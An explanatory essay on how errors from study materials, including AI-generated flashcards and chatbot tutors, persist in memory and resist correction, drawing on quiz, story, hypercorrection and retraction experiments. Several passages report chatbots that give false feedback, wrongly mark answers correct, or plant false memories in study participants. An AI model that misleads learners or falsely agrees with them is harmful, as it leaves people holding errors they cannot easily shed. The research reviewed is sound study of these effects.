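Whether a learner can catch wrong feedback also depends on the subject. In much of school maths, she can test a suspicious step herself. If the feedback on 3x = 12 gives x = 9, she can put 9 back into the equation and get 27 instead of 12. She can't use a quick calculation to check the definition of a p-value or where Pol Pot went to university.

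Prior knowledge seems to have protected people from wrong feedback in some studies but made them more vulnerable in another. It protected doctors from bad advice about skin lesions, and Metcalfe and Eich's students from false answers to questions they had got right. The faulty chatbot did the most harm to people who knew little statistics. But in the programming course, false praise harmed stronger students more than weaker ones.

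The results fit together if knowledge protects a student only when something makes her use it, as with the false facts in stories. A doctor who recognises a harmless mole has a reason to doubt an AI that calls it cancer. A strong programming student whose wrong answer is marked correct has no such reason, because the mark matches what she already thinks. The more she trusts her own judgement, the less reason she has to read the sample answer below. So a confident student may be much better protected against a tutor that wrongly corrects her than against one that wrongly agrees.

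In all six experiments, the researchers measured the damage by the end of the session, within hours at most. Steinbach and colleagues ask for long-term studies, and their own result could improve or worsen with time. Learners who worked out the answers despite the feedback may remember them unusually well, because they had to think. Or they may remember the faulty explanation but forget that they didn't believe it.

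## How long uncorrected errors last

A student who gives a false answer at the end of a study session may forget it within days. Psychologists have tested how long such answers last using wrong quiz options and false facts in stories, both of which resemble errors in AI-generated study materials.

### Quiz errors after a week

By 2010, researchers knew that the benefits of taking a quiz survive a delay, but nobody had checked whether the harm does too. In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio, Agarwal, Marsh and Roediger gave students multiple-choice and cued-recall tests straight after studying and a week later, assigning different questions to different combinations of these tests.

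A week after studying, students still gave more right answers to questions that had been on the multiple-choice quiz, but also more of the quiz's lures (its wrong options). Both effects were smaller than on the first day. In a doctoral thesis reviewing this research, *Controlled and Automatic Influences of Multiple Choice Testing*, Alamri (2022) describes the harm as only slightly smaller after the week.

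Both effects were larger when students took the quiz a week after studying, but this doesn't show that late quizzes have longer-lasting effects. These students took the recall test in the same session, so they had little time to forget the quiz. They had also had a week to forget what they had studied, which probably led them to choose more wrong options. The fairest measure of how long an error lasts comes from students who took the quiz on the first day and the recall test a week later.

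Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues think that the benefit and the harm both depend on *recollection*, which means consciously remembering an earlier experience, such as choosing an answer on a quiz. The harm shrank along with the benefit over the week, which fits recollection better than *familiarity*, a vague sense of having met something before. Familiarity tends to fade more slowly than recollection. If lures came back mainly because they felt familiar, the harm might have grown as students forgot where they had met the lures but still found them familiar.

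Alamri cites a supporting result from Roediger and colleagues (2010), in which 78% of the wrong answers students gave on a final test were ones they had chosen on the earlier quiz. People mostly seem to repeat answers they committed to.

The harm had disappeared within a week in the online experiment by Cantor and colleagues, but the participants were recovering half-forgotten knowledge. Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues tested people on material they had just studied, which is closer to the position of a student meeting a topic for the first time.

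### Answers that turn up in the wrong place

Learning an answer to one question can also cause mistakes on other questions. Alamri describes experiments by Higham and colleagues (2016) in which students read texts, took a multiple-choice quiz with feedback after each question, and then took a second multiple-choice test either immediately or seven days later. Some questions on the second test were new but had the same four options as a quiz question, with a different correct answer.

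Students did worse on these questions than on completely new ones, and the week's delay did not change that gap. They tended to choose the option that the earlier feedback had accurately marked as correct, although it was now wrong.

The same could happen with a false answer. A student who has wrongly learned from a flashcard that many Khmer Rouge leaders studied in the Soviet Union might choose "the Soviet Union" when a quiz asks which country was the Khmer Rouge's main foreign backer (it was China). A teacher who counted only the answers to the original question would miss this mistake. But Higham and colleagues used a multiple-choice final test, which lets students pick a familiar option, and the effect might be weaker when students have to produce an answer themselves.

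### When the false memory outlasts the true one

True and false memories don't always fade at the same speed. Psychologists often study this with lists of related words. People might read "bed, rest, tired, dream" and later recall "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

*The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review, reports that people forgot the false word more slowly than the real ones in some studies but not in others. In one study, people tried to recall the lists three times in a single session without seeing them again. Over the three tests, they recalled the false word more often but did not recall more of the real words. When people studied the lists three times and took more tests, they recalled the real words more often than the false one.

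The usual explanation is that people store both the exact words and the *gist*, or general meaning, and practise the gist each time they try to recall the list. This strengthens their memory of the false word because it fits the gist, but they need to see the list again to strengthen their memory of the real words.

This explanation suggests that errors in study materials should last longest when they fit the gist of what a student remembers. A student who remembers only that the Khmer Rouge were communists can reconstruct the wrong answer "the Soviet Union" from that gist, but not "France". Word lists are very different from Cambodian history, though, and people in the word-list studies come up with the false word themselves, whereas study materials supply the error.

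### False facts from stories

The story experiments that tested people within one session showed that readers pick up false facts even when they already know the correct ones. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) followed the effect for a week and also found that people picked up more from stories they read more than once.

After a week, the stories had the strongest effect on questions that people had already answered in the first session. Answering them once seems to have helped people remember what they had read, including the false parts. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the testing effect applies to errors from study materials, but these people had taken only one earlier test, and students who use flashcards test themselves many times.

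The readers were aware that they were using the stories to answer questions, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave. Few readers can have believed those answers beforehand, so most of those who thought they had must have been wrong.

A student who tries to look up everything she learned from an AI deck before an exam may still miss errors. She will skip any fact she thinks she already knew, and some of those facts may have come from the deck.

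### From a doubtful claim to apparent knowledge

*Fact learning*, an experiment by researchers at Stony Brook and Duke universities, shows part of how this happens. People read stories containing correct and misleading information, then took general-knowledge tests immediately and after a delay. For each answer, they said whether they remembered learning it, just knew it, or only found it familiar.

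Over two days, people's judgments of the facts from the stories shifted from "remember" to "just know", meaning they still knew the answer but no longer recalled learning it. The pattern was similar for true and false facts.

Adults don't remember where they learned most of their well-established knowledge, so a missing source doesn't seem suspicious and may even feel like a sign of solid knowledge.

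On the first evening, the student with the flashcard might think, "the card says they studied in the Soviet Union, but the chatbot might have that wrong". A few weeks later she may have forgotten which deck the claim came from and simply think, "they studied in the Soviet Union". Her doubt depended on remembering the source, so it disappeared without her finding any reason to drop it.

In the same experiment, however, repeated testing reduced the shift from remembering to just knowing. A student who reviews a card often may therefore keep both the error and the memory of where it came from, which would help her if someone later told her that the deck was unreliable. But the experiment covered only two days, and people who had taken several tests may have been remembering the earlier tests more than the story. A student who remembers only that she has practised an answer many times has no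 reason to doubt it.

### What practice should do to a false flashcard

Roediger and Karpicke (2006) ran some of the best-known experiments on how retrieval affects forgetting, separately from their review of the testing effect. In one, students studied a short prose passage over four periods. Some read it in all four, some read it in three and wrote down what they could recall in the fourth, and some read it only in the first and recalled it in the other three. Nobody got feedback.

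| What students did | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

Students who only reread the material scored highest after five minutes and lowest after a week. Their scores fell 43 points in that time, compared with 10 points for students who had practised recall.

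If errors behave in the same way, a test at the end of a session could rank study materials in the wrong order. Students who reread an AI summary containing a mistake might repeat it more often that afternoon than students who practised the same mistake on flashcards, but less often in the exam. The single-session experiments with AI tutors couldn't have detected this reversal.

Flashcard programs go further than these experiments by also controlling when students see each card. In programs such as Anki, a student tries to answer a question, turns the card over and records whether she was right. The program waits longer before showing the card again if she was right, and brings it back soon if she was wrong. This method, called *spaced repetition*, saves time because cards the student knows appear less and less often.

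The following hypothetical example shows what such a program would do with the Khmer Rouge card if each successful answer multiplied the gap between reviews by about two and a half. The example is inferred from the testing effect, because the students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments practised an accurate passage.

| Review | Days after she made the deck | Gap since she last saw the card | Gap the program sets if she answers "the Soviet Union" |
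|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 day | 3 days |
| 2 | 4 | 3 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 12 | 8 days | 20 days |
| 4 | 32 | 20 days | 50 days |
| 5 | 82 | 50 days | 125 days |

After the fifth review, the program classifies the card as well learned and doesn't show it again until day 207, almost seven months after she made the deck. She has spent perhaps half a minute on it in total.

The student might forget the wrong answer at some point, but the program would then show her the card again soon, and she would relearn it. These programs commonly time each review so that the student has about a 90% chance of remembering the answer, which gives her about a 59% chance of getting through all five reviews without a slip (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). Within a week, ordinary forgetting removed most of the invented answers that Cantor and colleagues' participants had read only once, but it no longer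 protects a student whose program keeps bringing the card back.

The worst case may be a student who learns the correct answer elsewhere. Suppose she reads a chapter on Pol Pot's years in Paris between the third and fourth reviews and answers "France" on day 32, but the card's answer is "the Soviet Union". If she trusts the card, she marks herself wrong, and the program shows her the card again the next day and a few days later, until she stops answering "France". If she trusts the chapter, she can fix the card in a few seconds. The long gaps between reviews give her a chance to learn the correct answer, but whether she corrects the error depends on which source she trusts.

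Psychologists disagree about how much lengthening the gaps between reviews adds to the benefit of practice. Storm, Bjork and Storm (2010) describe an experiment by Karpicke and Roediger in which expanding gaps gave better recall than equal gaps after ten minutes but worse recall after two days. In their own study, expanding gaps improved recall of a passage a week later, but only when the task between reviews interfered strongly with memory of the passage. A student who reviews the Khmer Rouge card among dozens of others about communist governments probably experiences plenty of interference. But practice would strengthen the student's memory of a false card under any of these schedules.

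### False memories from chatbots

Other experiments tested whether real chatbots could change what people remembered. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for showing that leading questions can alter eyewitnesses' memories, worked on two of these experiments.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it. Five of the questions were misleading because they assumed a false detail, as "What colour was the getaway car?" would if the robbers had left on foot. Some people answered in a survey, some to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some to a language-model chatbot that could respond to what they said. The study compared these groups with a control group.

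Immediately afterwards, people who used the language-model chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. A week later, the number had not fallen, and they were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

This seems more worrying than the quiz results, where the harm shrank over a week. One likely reason is that the researchers tested people's memories immediately as well as a week later, and the first test may have strengthened the false memories, as it seems to have done with the false facts from stories. Memory for a video may also behave differently from memory for facts in a textbook, because a witness who adds a car to a robbery has changed her memory of something she saw and can't look up.

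The second experiment is closer to studying. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), 180 people read an article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-generated summary of it, others discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot, and a control group did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the discussions were accurate, and the rest mixed false details with facts from the article.

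People then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the article. Those who had talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones, and were less confident in their true memories than people who had used the honest versions. Misleading summaries led to slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance.

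The result suggests that an error does more harm in a conversation than in a summary, perhaps because a conversation makes the student respond to it. With only 36 people per condition, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summaries. Participants were also asked what the article had contained, not what was true. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that the study tested only immediate recall and that the article was participants' only other source. Students usually have a textbook, a teacher and classmates as well.

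### After the first week

The experiments on AI tutors that made errors measured learning within hours at most. The witness study tested people after a week, but they hadn't been trying to learn anything.

A single quiz can still affect memory of right answers a month later. Alamri describes an experiment by Butler and Roediger (2007) in which students watched recorded lectures and then either took a quiz on some of the content or studied a summary of it. After a month, both groups remembered more than students who had only watched the lectures, even when the quiz came without feedback. Lures might last that long too, since they faded along with the right answers over the first week, but Alamri doesn't report how often students gave them in this experiment.

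People generally forget quickly at first and more slowly later. In the invented flashcard experiment, the rise above the baseline rate fell from 49 points to 18 in the first week, so it would probably fall by far less than 31 points in the second. End-of-term university exams often come ten weeks or more after the first lectures. How much of the 18-point rise would remain by then depends largely on whether the student uses the wrong answer again. If she writes "the Soviet Union" in an essay in the third week and the marker doesn't notice, she has practised it once more.

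## Whether giving the right answer removes the error

If the marker notices "the Soviet Union" in the student's essay, the obvious response is to cross it out and write "France". Psychologists have often tested how well this kind of correction works, mostly with quizzes, because they can control exactly what a student sees after a wrong answer. Seeing the right answer usually helps a lot, but it doesn't erase the wrong one, which can return if the student forgets the correction.

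### Feedback on a quiz, a week later

Butler and Roediger's *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* reports the most useful experiment on wrong quiz options, because it tested memory after a week. In the experiment, 72 students took a multiple-choice quiz on a set of passages, some of which they had read beforehand. They received no feedback, the right answers immediately, or the right answers after a delay. In the test a week later, they answered the questions again in cued recall, without any options.

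| Feedback on the quiz | Right answers a week later | Lures given a week later | Did having read the passage reduce lures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 24% | Yes |
| Immediate | 45% | 15% | No |
| Delayed | 56% | 14% | No |

Students gave one of a question's lures 16% of the time when the question hadn't been on the quiz. The quiz without feedback raised that baseline rate by 8 percentage points, and the quiz with feedback didn't raise it at all. Seeing the right answer once removed the whole negative suggestion effect, which was still absent a week later.

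The baseline rate, at which students give lures as answers without having seen the quiz, is high. It was 4% to 6% in Roediger and Marsh's 2005 experiment, in which the researchers warned students not to guess. Many of the lures that remained after feedback were probably guesses students would have made without the quiz, and feedback can't bring intrusions far below the baseline unless students remember the feedback well.

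The last column of the table shows that reading the passage protected students from lures only if they got no feedback. A student who has read about a subject can sometimes reject a false option herself, but with feedback she doesn't need to. So feedback probably matters most to students quizzed on something they haven't studied.

Feedback also helps students remember correct answers they weren't confident about. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) found that it doubled how often students retained them. A student who correctly guesses "France" but isn't told the guess was right has little reason to remember it.

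### Does feedback have to be immediate?

In Butler and Roediger's experiment, delayed feedback led to more right answers than immediate feedback. A common explanation is that people remember something better when they meet it twice with a gap in between, and delayed feedback creates such a gap. But other experiments have favored immediate feedback. In *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective confidence* (2013), Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber asked students general-knowledge questions and showed them the right answers either at once or about six minutes later. The timing made no difference on a second test in the same session, but on a second test 48 hours later, students corrected 51% of their errors after immediate feedback and 42% after delayed feedback.

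In a further experiment with a 25-minute delay, the figures were 46% and 40%, but the difference disappeared in a third experiment with a 48-hour wait. The timing of feedback within a study session therefore seems to matter less than whether students get any. A small group who got no feedback scored 46% on the second test, about what the others had scored on the first. Students who got feedback and took the second test in the same session scored about 80%.

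These delays are all short compared with the weeks a student with a faulty flashcard may go without seeing a correction. Sitzman and colleagues' students also spent the delay on other questions or on puzzles such as Sudoku, and didn't practise their wrong answers.

### Why people correct confident mistakes more often

When people are given the right answer, they are more likely to correct mistakes they were confident about, a finding called the hypercorrection effect. Janet Metcalfe and Brady Butterfield expected the opposite when they ran the experiment that revealed it, because a confident answer usually comes to mind quickly and easily, and strong memories tend to interfere with learning something new.

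In *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) asked participants general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer and showed them the right answer when they made a mistake. When participants tried some of the questions again a few minutes later, they gave the right answer for 61% of the mistakes they had been unsure of, 81% of those they had been moderately sure of and 87% of those they had been very sure of.

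One explanation for this is that people who are certain of an answer are surprised to learn it is wrong, so they pay more attention to the correction and remember it better. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this by giving people a second task. While the right answer was on the screen for a second and a half, the computer sometimes played a faint tone, and people had to press the space bar when they heard it. If a correction absorbed their attention, they should miss more tones.

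Students did miss more tones after confident mistakes, in two experiments with 36 and 39 participants. They were also more likely to remember the right answer later if they had missed the tone that accompanied it. The results for right answers also support the explanation, because students missed more tones when they had been unsure and so were surprised to be right.

Brain recordings also provide evidence of surprise. About a third of a second after people learn that an answer was wrong, their brains produce a larger electrical response if they had been confident in it. A similar response follows unexpected events. The response was larger for mistakes that people later corrected. People are also more likely to remember the colour of a correction's text if they had been confident in their wrong answer, although nobody asked them to learn it.

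The other explanation is prior knowledge. Sitzman and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a lot about European geography and says that the capital of Scotland is Glasgow. Her knowledge of the subject makes her confident, but it also means she has probably heard that the capital is Edinburgh, so the correction only has to remind her of something she half knows.

Earlier work by Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn supported this explanation. They gave people a second try before showing them the answer, and people were more likely to get it right if they had been confident in their mistake. These people must already have known something about the right answer, since they had not yet seen a correction that could surprise them.

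Sitzman and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They reasoned that if surprise causes most of the hypercorrection effect, the effect should shrink when people can no longer remember how confident they were. After 25 minutes, students recalled their confidence ratings much less accurately than they did straight away, but the hypercorrection effect was the same size after immediate and delayed feedback.

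This is weaker evidence against surprise than it looks, because a student who rereads the question may feel sure of her old answer again, even if she can't remember whether she rated her confidence 70 or 90 out of 100. The correction could then surprise her just as much.

After showing 32 students each right answer, Sitzman and colleagues also asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether they had "known it all along". This rating predicted which mistakes students would correct 48 hours later far better than their confidence did. The gamma correlations were 0.71 and 0.27, where zero means no association. In a statistical model that included both ratings, confidence added little or nothing to the prediction.

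The students gave the "known it all along" rating after they had seen the answer, so it may partly reflect how easy the answer looked to remember. A comparison of easy and hard questions avoids this problem, because the researchers took the difficulty of each question from other people's scores:

| Difficulty of the question | Mistakes corrected 48 hours later | Average confidence in the mistakes, out of 100 |
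|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–84% | 14–16 |
| Medium | 57–63% | 14–16 |
| Hard | 25–26% | 13–14 |

The ranges cover immediate and delayed feedback. Students were about equally unsure of their mistakes on all three kinds of question, but they corrected more than three times as many on the easy ones. Confidence can't explain this difference, so the cause must be what students already knew or something else that makes answers to easy questions easier to learn.

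Both explanations are probably partly right. Butterfield and Metcalfe reanalyzed their first experiment and found that confidence still predicted correction, though only slightly, after they allowed for how hard each question was. They conclude that surprise and familiarity both contribute, while Sitzman and colleagues think prior knowledge explains most of the effect.

If surprise were enough to make a correction stick, a student who firmly believed a false AI-generated flashcard would be well placed to learn the right answer. If prior knowledge matters more, her confidence would help only if she also knew something about the truth. The history student who once read about Pol Pot's years in Paris may need only a reminder. But if everything she knows about Cambodia comes from the faulty deck, "France" is a new fact that contradicts what she learned, and her chance of remembering it after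 one correction may be closer to the figure for hard questions.

*Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* reports the hypercorrection effect outside trivia, among college students who answered questions on the material in their introductory horticulture course. Students who knew more beforehand tended to be more confident in their mistakes and to correct them more effectively, as the prior-knowledge explanation predicts.

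### Confident mistakes that come back

The early experiments mostly retested people within minutes. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (Butler, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) examines what happens later. In its experiment, 50 Duke undergraduates answered 120 questions on basic science, such as what a camel stores in its hump, rated their confidence in each answer, and then saw the right one. Half took the test again six minutes later and the other half a week later.

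The students who waited six minutes corrected 86% of their mistakes, and those who waited a week corrected 56%, although the feedback had been clear and accurate. Students in both groups were more likely to correct the mistakes they had been surest of.

But when students had forgotten the correction after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original mistake if they had been confident about it. This sounds like a contradiction, but both patterns can hold at once, as these invented figures show:

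| What students write a week after the correction | 100 mistakes they were sure of | 100 mistakes they were unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 64 | 48 |
| The same mistake again | 20 | 10 |
| Something else, or nothing | 16 | 42 |

In this example, students correct more of their confident mistakes than their unsure ones. But among the mistakes they fail to correct, they repeat 20 of 36 confident ones and only 10 of 52 unsure ones. Students who forget the correction can fall back on their old answer if they were sure of it, while those who were unsure leave a blank or make a new guess.

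A teacher who checks a correction the same afternoon would therefore find that nearly everyone gives the right answer, and that the students who had been most wrong seem to have learned the most. By the end of the following week, those students might be writing the old answer again.

### The old answer stays in memory

Confident mistakes can return because a correction adds a new answer to memory without removing the old one. In the second test of Butterfield and Metcalfe's first experiment, people wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they thought was right. The original mistake was among the three for 51% of the mistakes they had been unsure of, 86% of those they had been moderately sure of and 77% of those they had been very sure of. People could still recall most of the mistakes they had been confident about, but had stopped believing them.

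At this stage, people were about 14% more likely to get a question right if they also remembered and listed their original mistake. The mistake may have served as a reminder, as when someone thinks, "I said Glasgow, but it's Edinburgh." Such reminders can't be the main cause of the hypercorrection effect, because the effect was just as strong when the mistake wasn't on the list.

A few minutes after a correction, students can easily recall it, so they give it instead of the old answer. A week later the correction has faded, as newly learned facts usually do, while an older answer that a student has used many times fades more slowly. Duke Today's *New Insights Into How to Correct False Knowledge*, an account of the 2011 experiment, compares this to changing phone numbers, when the old number keeps coming to mind. People know their number has changed, but they may still give the old one if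 they answer without thinking.

The student in the flashcard example has practiced "the Soviet Union" on four evenings and seen "France" once, in a correction on her essay. In the following week, she will probably remember the correction. In an exam at the end of term, she may remember that she was corrected on this question but not the new answer. If she writes something anyway, it will most likely be the old answer.

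The flashcard error might still be easier to correct than the mistakes in the 2011 experiment, though no experiment has compared the two. Duke students who gave a confident wrong answer about camels may have believed it since childhood, while an error from a study deck may be only a few weeks old.

### Practising the correction

The psychologist Andrew Butler, who led the 2011 experiment, told Duke Today that giving feedback once isn't enough to correct a deeply entrenched error for long. He recommends that students practise retrieving the right answer. This strengthens the correction through the testing effect, which may also have helped entrench the error.

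Metcalfe and Miele (2014), in *Hypercorrection of high confidence errors*, found that testing people on their corrected answers improved their performance on a delayed test and prevented the original errors from returning. Preventing their return matters as much as the improvement because confident mistakes are the most likely to come back.

Practising recall should work better than rereading the correction, as it did with Roediger and Karpicke's prose passage. A student who rereads "France" next to a crossed-out "Soviet Union" can recognise it without effort, but if she covers it and answers the question, she finds out whether she can remember it. If the old answer comes to mind first, she can uncover the right one and correct herself again.

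Spacing the practice over days or weeks also makes sense, because the correction will have begun to fade before each recall. Starting soon would be best, since students in the 2011 experiment failed to correct 44% of their mistakes after a week without practice.

Flashcard programs suit this well, but editing a card usually leaves its review schedule unchanged. Suppose a student reviews the Khmer Rouge card on day 32, answers "the Soviet Union" and marks herself right, and the program sets the next review for day 82. Two days later her teacher corrects her, and she changes the back of the card to "France". If the schedule stays the same, she won't see the card for another 48 days, and by then she may have forgotten the correction. Resetting the card avoids this, because the program then treats it as new and shows it again within a day or so.

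Teachers often go over an exam only once, with no spaced practice on the corrections. The Learning Scientists' *Confident and Wrong*, a guide for teachers, recommends treating this review as a learning activity in its own right. That is good advice, but the 2011 results suggest that teachers should also ask the same questions again a week or two later.

### An AI tutor that makes students correct themselves

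After a student makes a mistake, an AI tutor can do more than state the right answer. It can explain what she did wrong or ask her questions until she finds the answer herself. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) compared these approaches in an experiment with 400 American adults.

The participants learned to turn word problems about fences into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. With x and y as the lengths of the sides, the right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The researchers excluded anyone who could already solve a simpler problem of this kind. Each participant then attempted three practice problems and got one of four types of feedback, chosen at random:

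| Feedback after each attempt | Average score on harder versions of the practice problems | Average length of the session |
|---|---|---|
| The correct equation only | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| The equation and a general explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| The same, with an AI explanation of the participant's own mistake | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| A conversation with an AI tutor | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

The AI tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the dog daycare, leaving out a whole side because of the gate. The tutor first asked for the length of fence without any gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side or only ten feet of it. The participant then worked out the right equation. If someone hadn't found the answer after six replies, the tutor stated it and explained why it was right.

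Participants made 206 errors in their first attempts and corrected 131 (64%) in conversation with the tutor. On the final test, they scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations. Asher and colleagues had preregistered a prediction of no benefit, which makes it less likely that they picked out a favourable result. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it didn't extend to a problem that combined several skills or to one that nobody had practised.

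Neither kind of explanation worked reliably better than showing people the correct equation, and the AI's comments on a participant's own mistake added no detectable benefit to a general explanation. Still, people who got explanations rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the equation did, so students' opinions of an AI tutor's explanations are a poor guide to how much they learn from them.

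Asher and colleagues think the participants may have known too little to use an explanation and could learn as much by comparing their own equation with the right one. This would fit Sitzman and colleagues' results, in which corrections worked best for students who already had some relevant knowledge.

The conversations took almost twice as long as the other kinds of feedback. If people in the other groups had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems, they might have done just as well. Asher and colleagues expect that the conversations would still work better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they didn't test this. The conversations also differed from the other feedback in several ways, including their encouraging tone, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

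This experiment measured learning only minutes after practice. The 2011 experiment suggests that some of the corrected mistakes would have returned within a week, whatever the type of feedback. The people who talked with the tutor might have kept more of their gains because they had produced the right equations themselves, or the 9-point difference might have disappeared.

### Where the right answer came from

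In all these experiments, the feedback was true because the researchers supplied it. Asher and colleagues gave even the AI tutor the correct equation for each problem and a prewritten explanation. A simple program, not the language model, checked participants' equations and accepted any equivalent form, which rules out rejections over wording or notation like GPT-4's in the Munich statistics exam.

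An ordinary chatbot has to work out the answer itself when a student asks for help with a problem it has never seen. If it gets the answer wrong, good teaching technique could make things worse. A tutor that treated the gate as ten extra feet of fence would ask patient, encouraging questions until the student wrote 2x + 2y + 10 = 500. Nobody has tested this, but she might find the error more convincing and easier to remember than the same error in a written solution, because she reasoned her way to it herself.

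Surprise can't help a student who has learned an error from an AI tutor unless something contradicts the error, and the tutor may simply agree with her. If the tutor wrongly corrects her when she is right, the surprise comes from a false correction. (In *Memory and truth*, though, people weren't reliably more likely to remember a false correction if they had been sure of their right answer.)

Students in these experiments also saw the right answer within 25 minutes of making a mistake, before they had used the wrong one again. A student with a faulty deck practices the error first and is corrected later, if at all. She may eventually get the right answer from her textbook, a teacher or a classmate, but only if someone notices that she has learned something false.

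A tutor that has the right answer can help only if the student hears from it. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, in which students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. Khanmigo mostly waited for students to ask, whereas the tutor in the fence experiment stepped in after every error. A student who believes a false flashcard is even less likely to ask, because she doesn't know she has made a mistake.

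## Why a later retraction may not be enough

The student may later learn that her card was wrong, perhaps because a teacher notices the mistake in her essay or a classmate warns her that the chatbot's history decks were full of errors. Unlike the feedback in the quiz experiments, such a warning often leaves out the right answer. "Ignore card 14, it's wrong" is a *retraction*, a statement that earlier information was false, with no explanation or replacement.

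In the continued influence effect, people keep reasoning with information they know has been withdrawn. The best-known demonstration is an experiment about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published the original experiment in 1988. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave a modified version to 64 University of Michigan students. Each student read 13 short messages about a fire investigation, one per page, without turning back.

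Most students read in the fifth message that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. They later read that this was a mistake and the closet had been empty, some on the next page and others near the end. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and then answered questions, ten of which required them to infer something, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The researchers counted answers that fitted the false story that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas.

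Students who read the correction late gave an average of 3.5 answers implying carelessness, and those who read it immediately gave 4.0. The control group's baseline was 1.3, since anyone might guess that a warehouse fire involved carelessness. Yet all the students in the late group and 91% of those in the immediate group recalled the correction. The pattern was the same when the few who didn't recall it were left out.

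Students probably used the false fact after learning that it was false, rather than just failing to undo conclusions they had already drawn from it. The immediate group read the correction on the next page, so they had hardly any time to draw conclusions before it, but they relied on the paint and gas as much as the late group did.

### A gap in the explanation

One explanation for this is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, paint and gas can no longer explain the intense fire and toxic fumes, and nothing replaces them. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested this explanation against the simpler idea that people use whatever they have recently read about.

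In the first experiment, with 61 students, one group read that the paint and gas were for sale in a shop across the street, where they couldn't have caused the fire. About 80% of this group could later say what the shop sold, but they gave 1.1 answers blaming paint and gas, compared with 3.4 in the group that had read about the closet and then the correction. So having paint in mind wasn't enough to make students blame it for the fire as often.

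The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a different cause would fill the gap left by the correction. Some students learned, along with the correction, that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. The table gives the average number of answers or mentions per student.

| What students read | Answers blaming paint and gas | Answers suggesting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
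|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Closet empty from the start, signs of arson | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

The bare retraction had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. Adding arson as an alternative cause reduced the answers blaming paint and gas nearly to the level of students who had never read about them. But the last column shows that the students who read about arson still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as anyone else who had read about them. They mostly used the new cause to explain the fire, but they still remembered the old one.

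A direct question may not show a teacher whether a correction has worked. In the first experiment, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire. The false idea came out mostly in answers to other questions. A student might likewise answer "no" if her teacher asks whether the Khmer Rouge leaders studied in the Soviet Union, and still write in an essay that Moscow trained the regime.

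### The lost "false" tag

The other main account is that people who learn that a claim is false store it in memory with a kind of tag that marks it as false. The tag is a detail about the claim, like where they heard it, and people easily forget such details. If they remember the claim without the tag, they take it to be true.

The students in the fire experiments still had the tag, since they could report the correction when asked about it. But a question about toxic fumes may have brought the paint to mind without the tag. Over time, people can lose the tag altogether.

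Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, followed 612 American adults for a month. Participants rated how strongly they believed 16 myths and 16 facts on a scale from 0 to 10. Two thirds of them then read a short text on each claim that said whether it was true or false, explained why and cited a reputable source. They rated their beliefs again immediately afterwards and a month later, and both times they also said whether the researchers had told them each claim was true or false.

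Belief in the myths fell after the corrections and partly recovered within the month. The researchers measured the recovery as the share of the original fall that was reversed. For example, if someone rates her belief in a myth 8 before the correction, 2 just after it and 4 a month later, the rating has regained two of the six points it lost, or a third.

How well people remembered the corrections accounted for 66% of the variation between them in how much their belief in the myths returned. Few people remembered a correction but rejected it, and their share stayed about the same over the month, while the share who had forgotten the correction quadrupled. Of those who believed a myth after a month, 57% thought the researchers had told them it was true.

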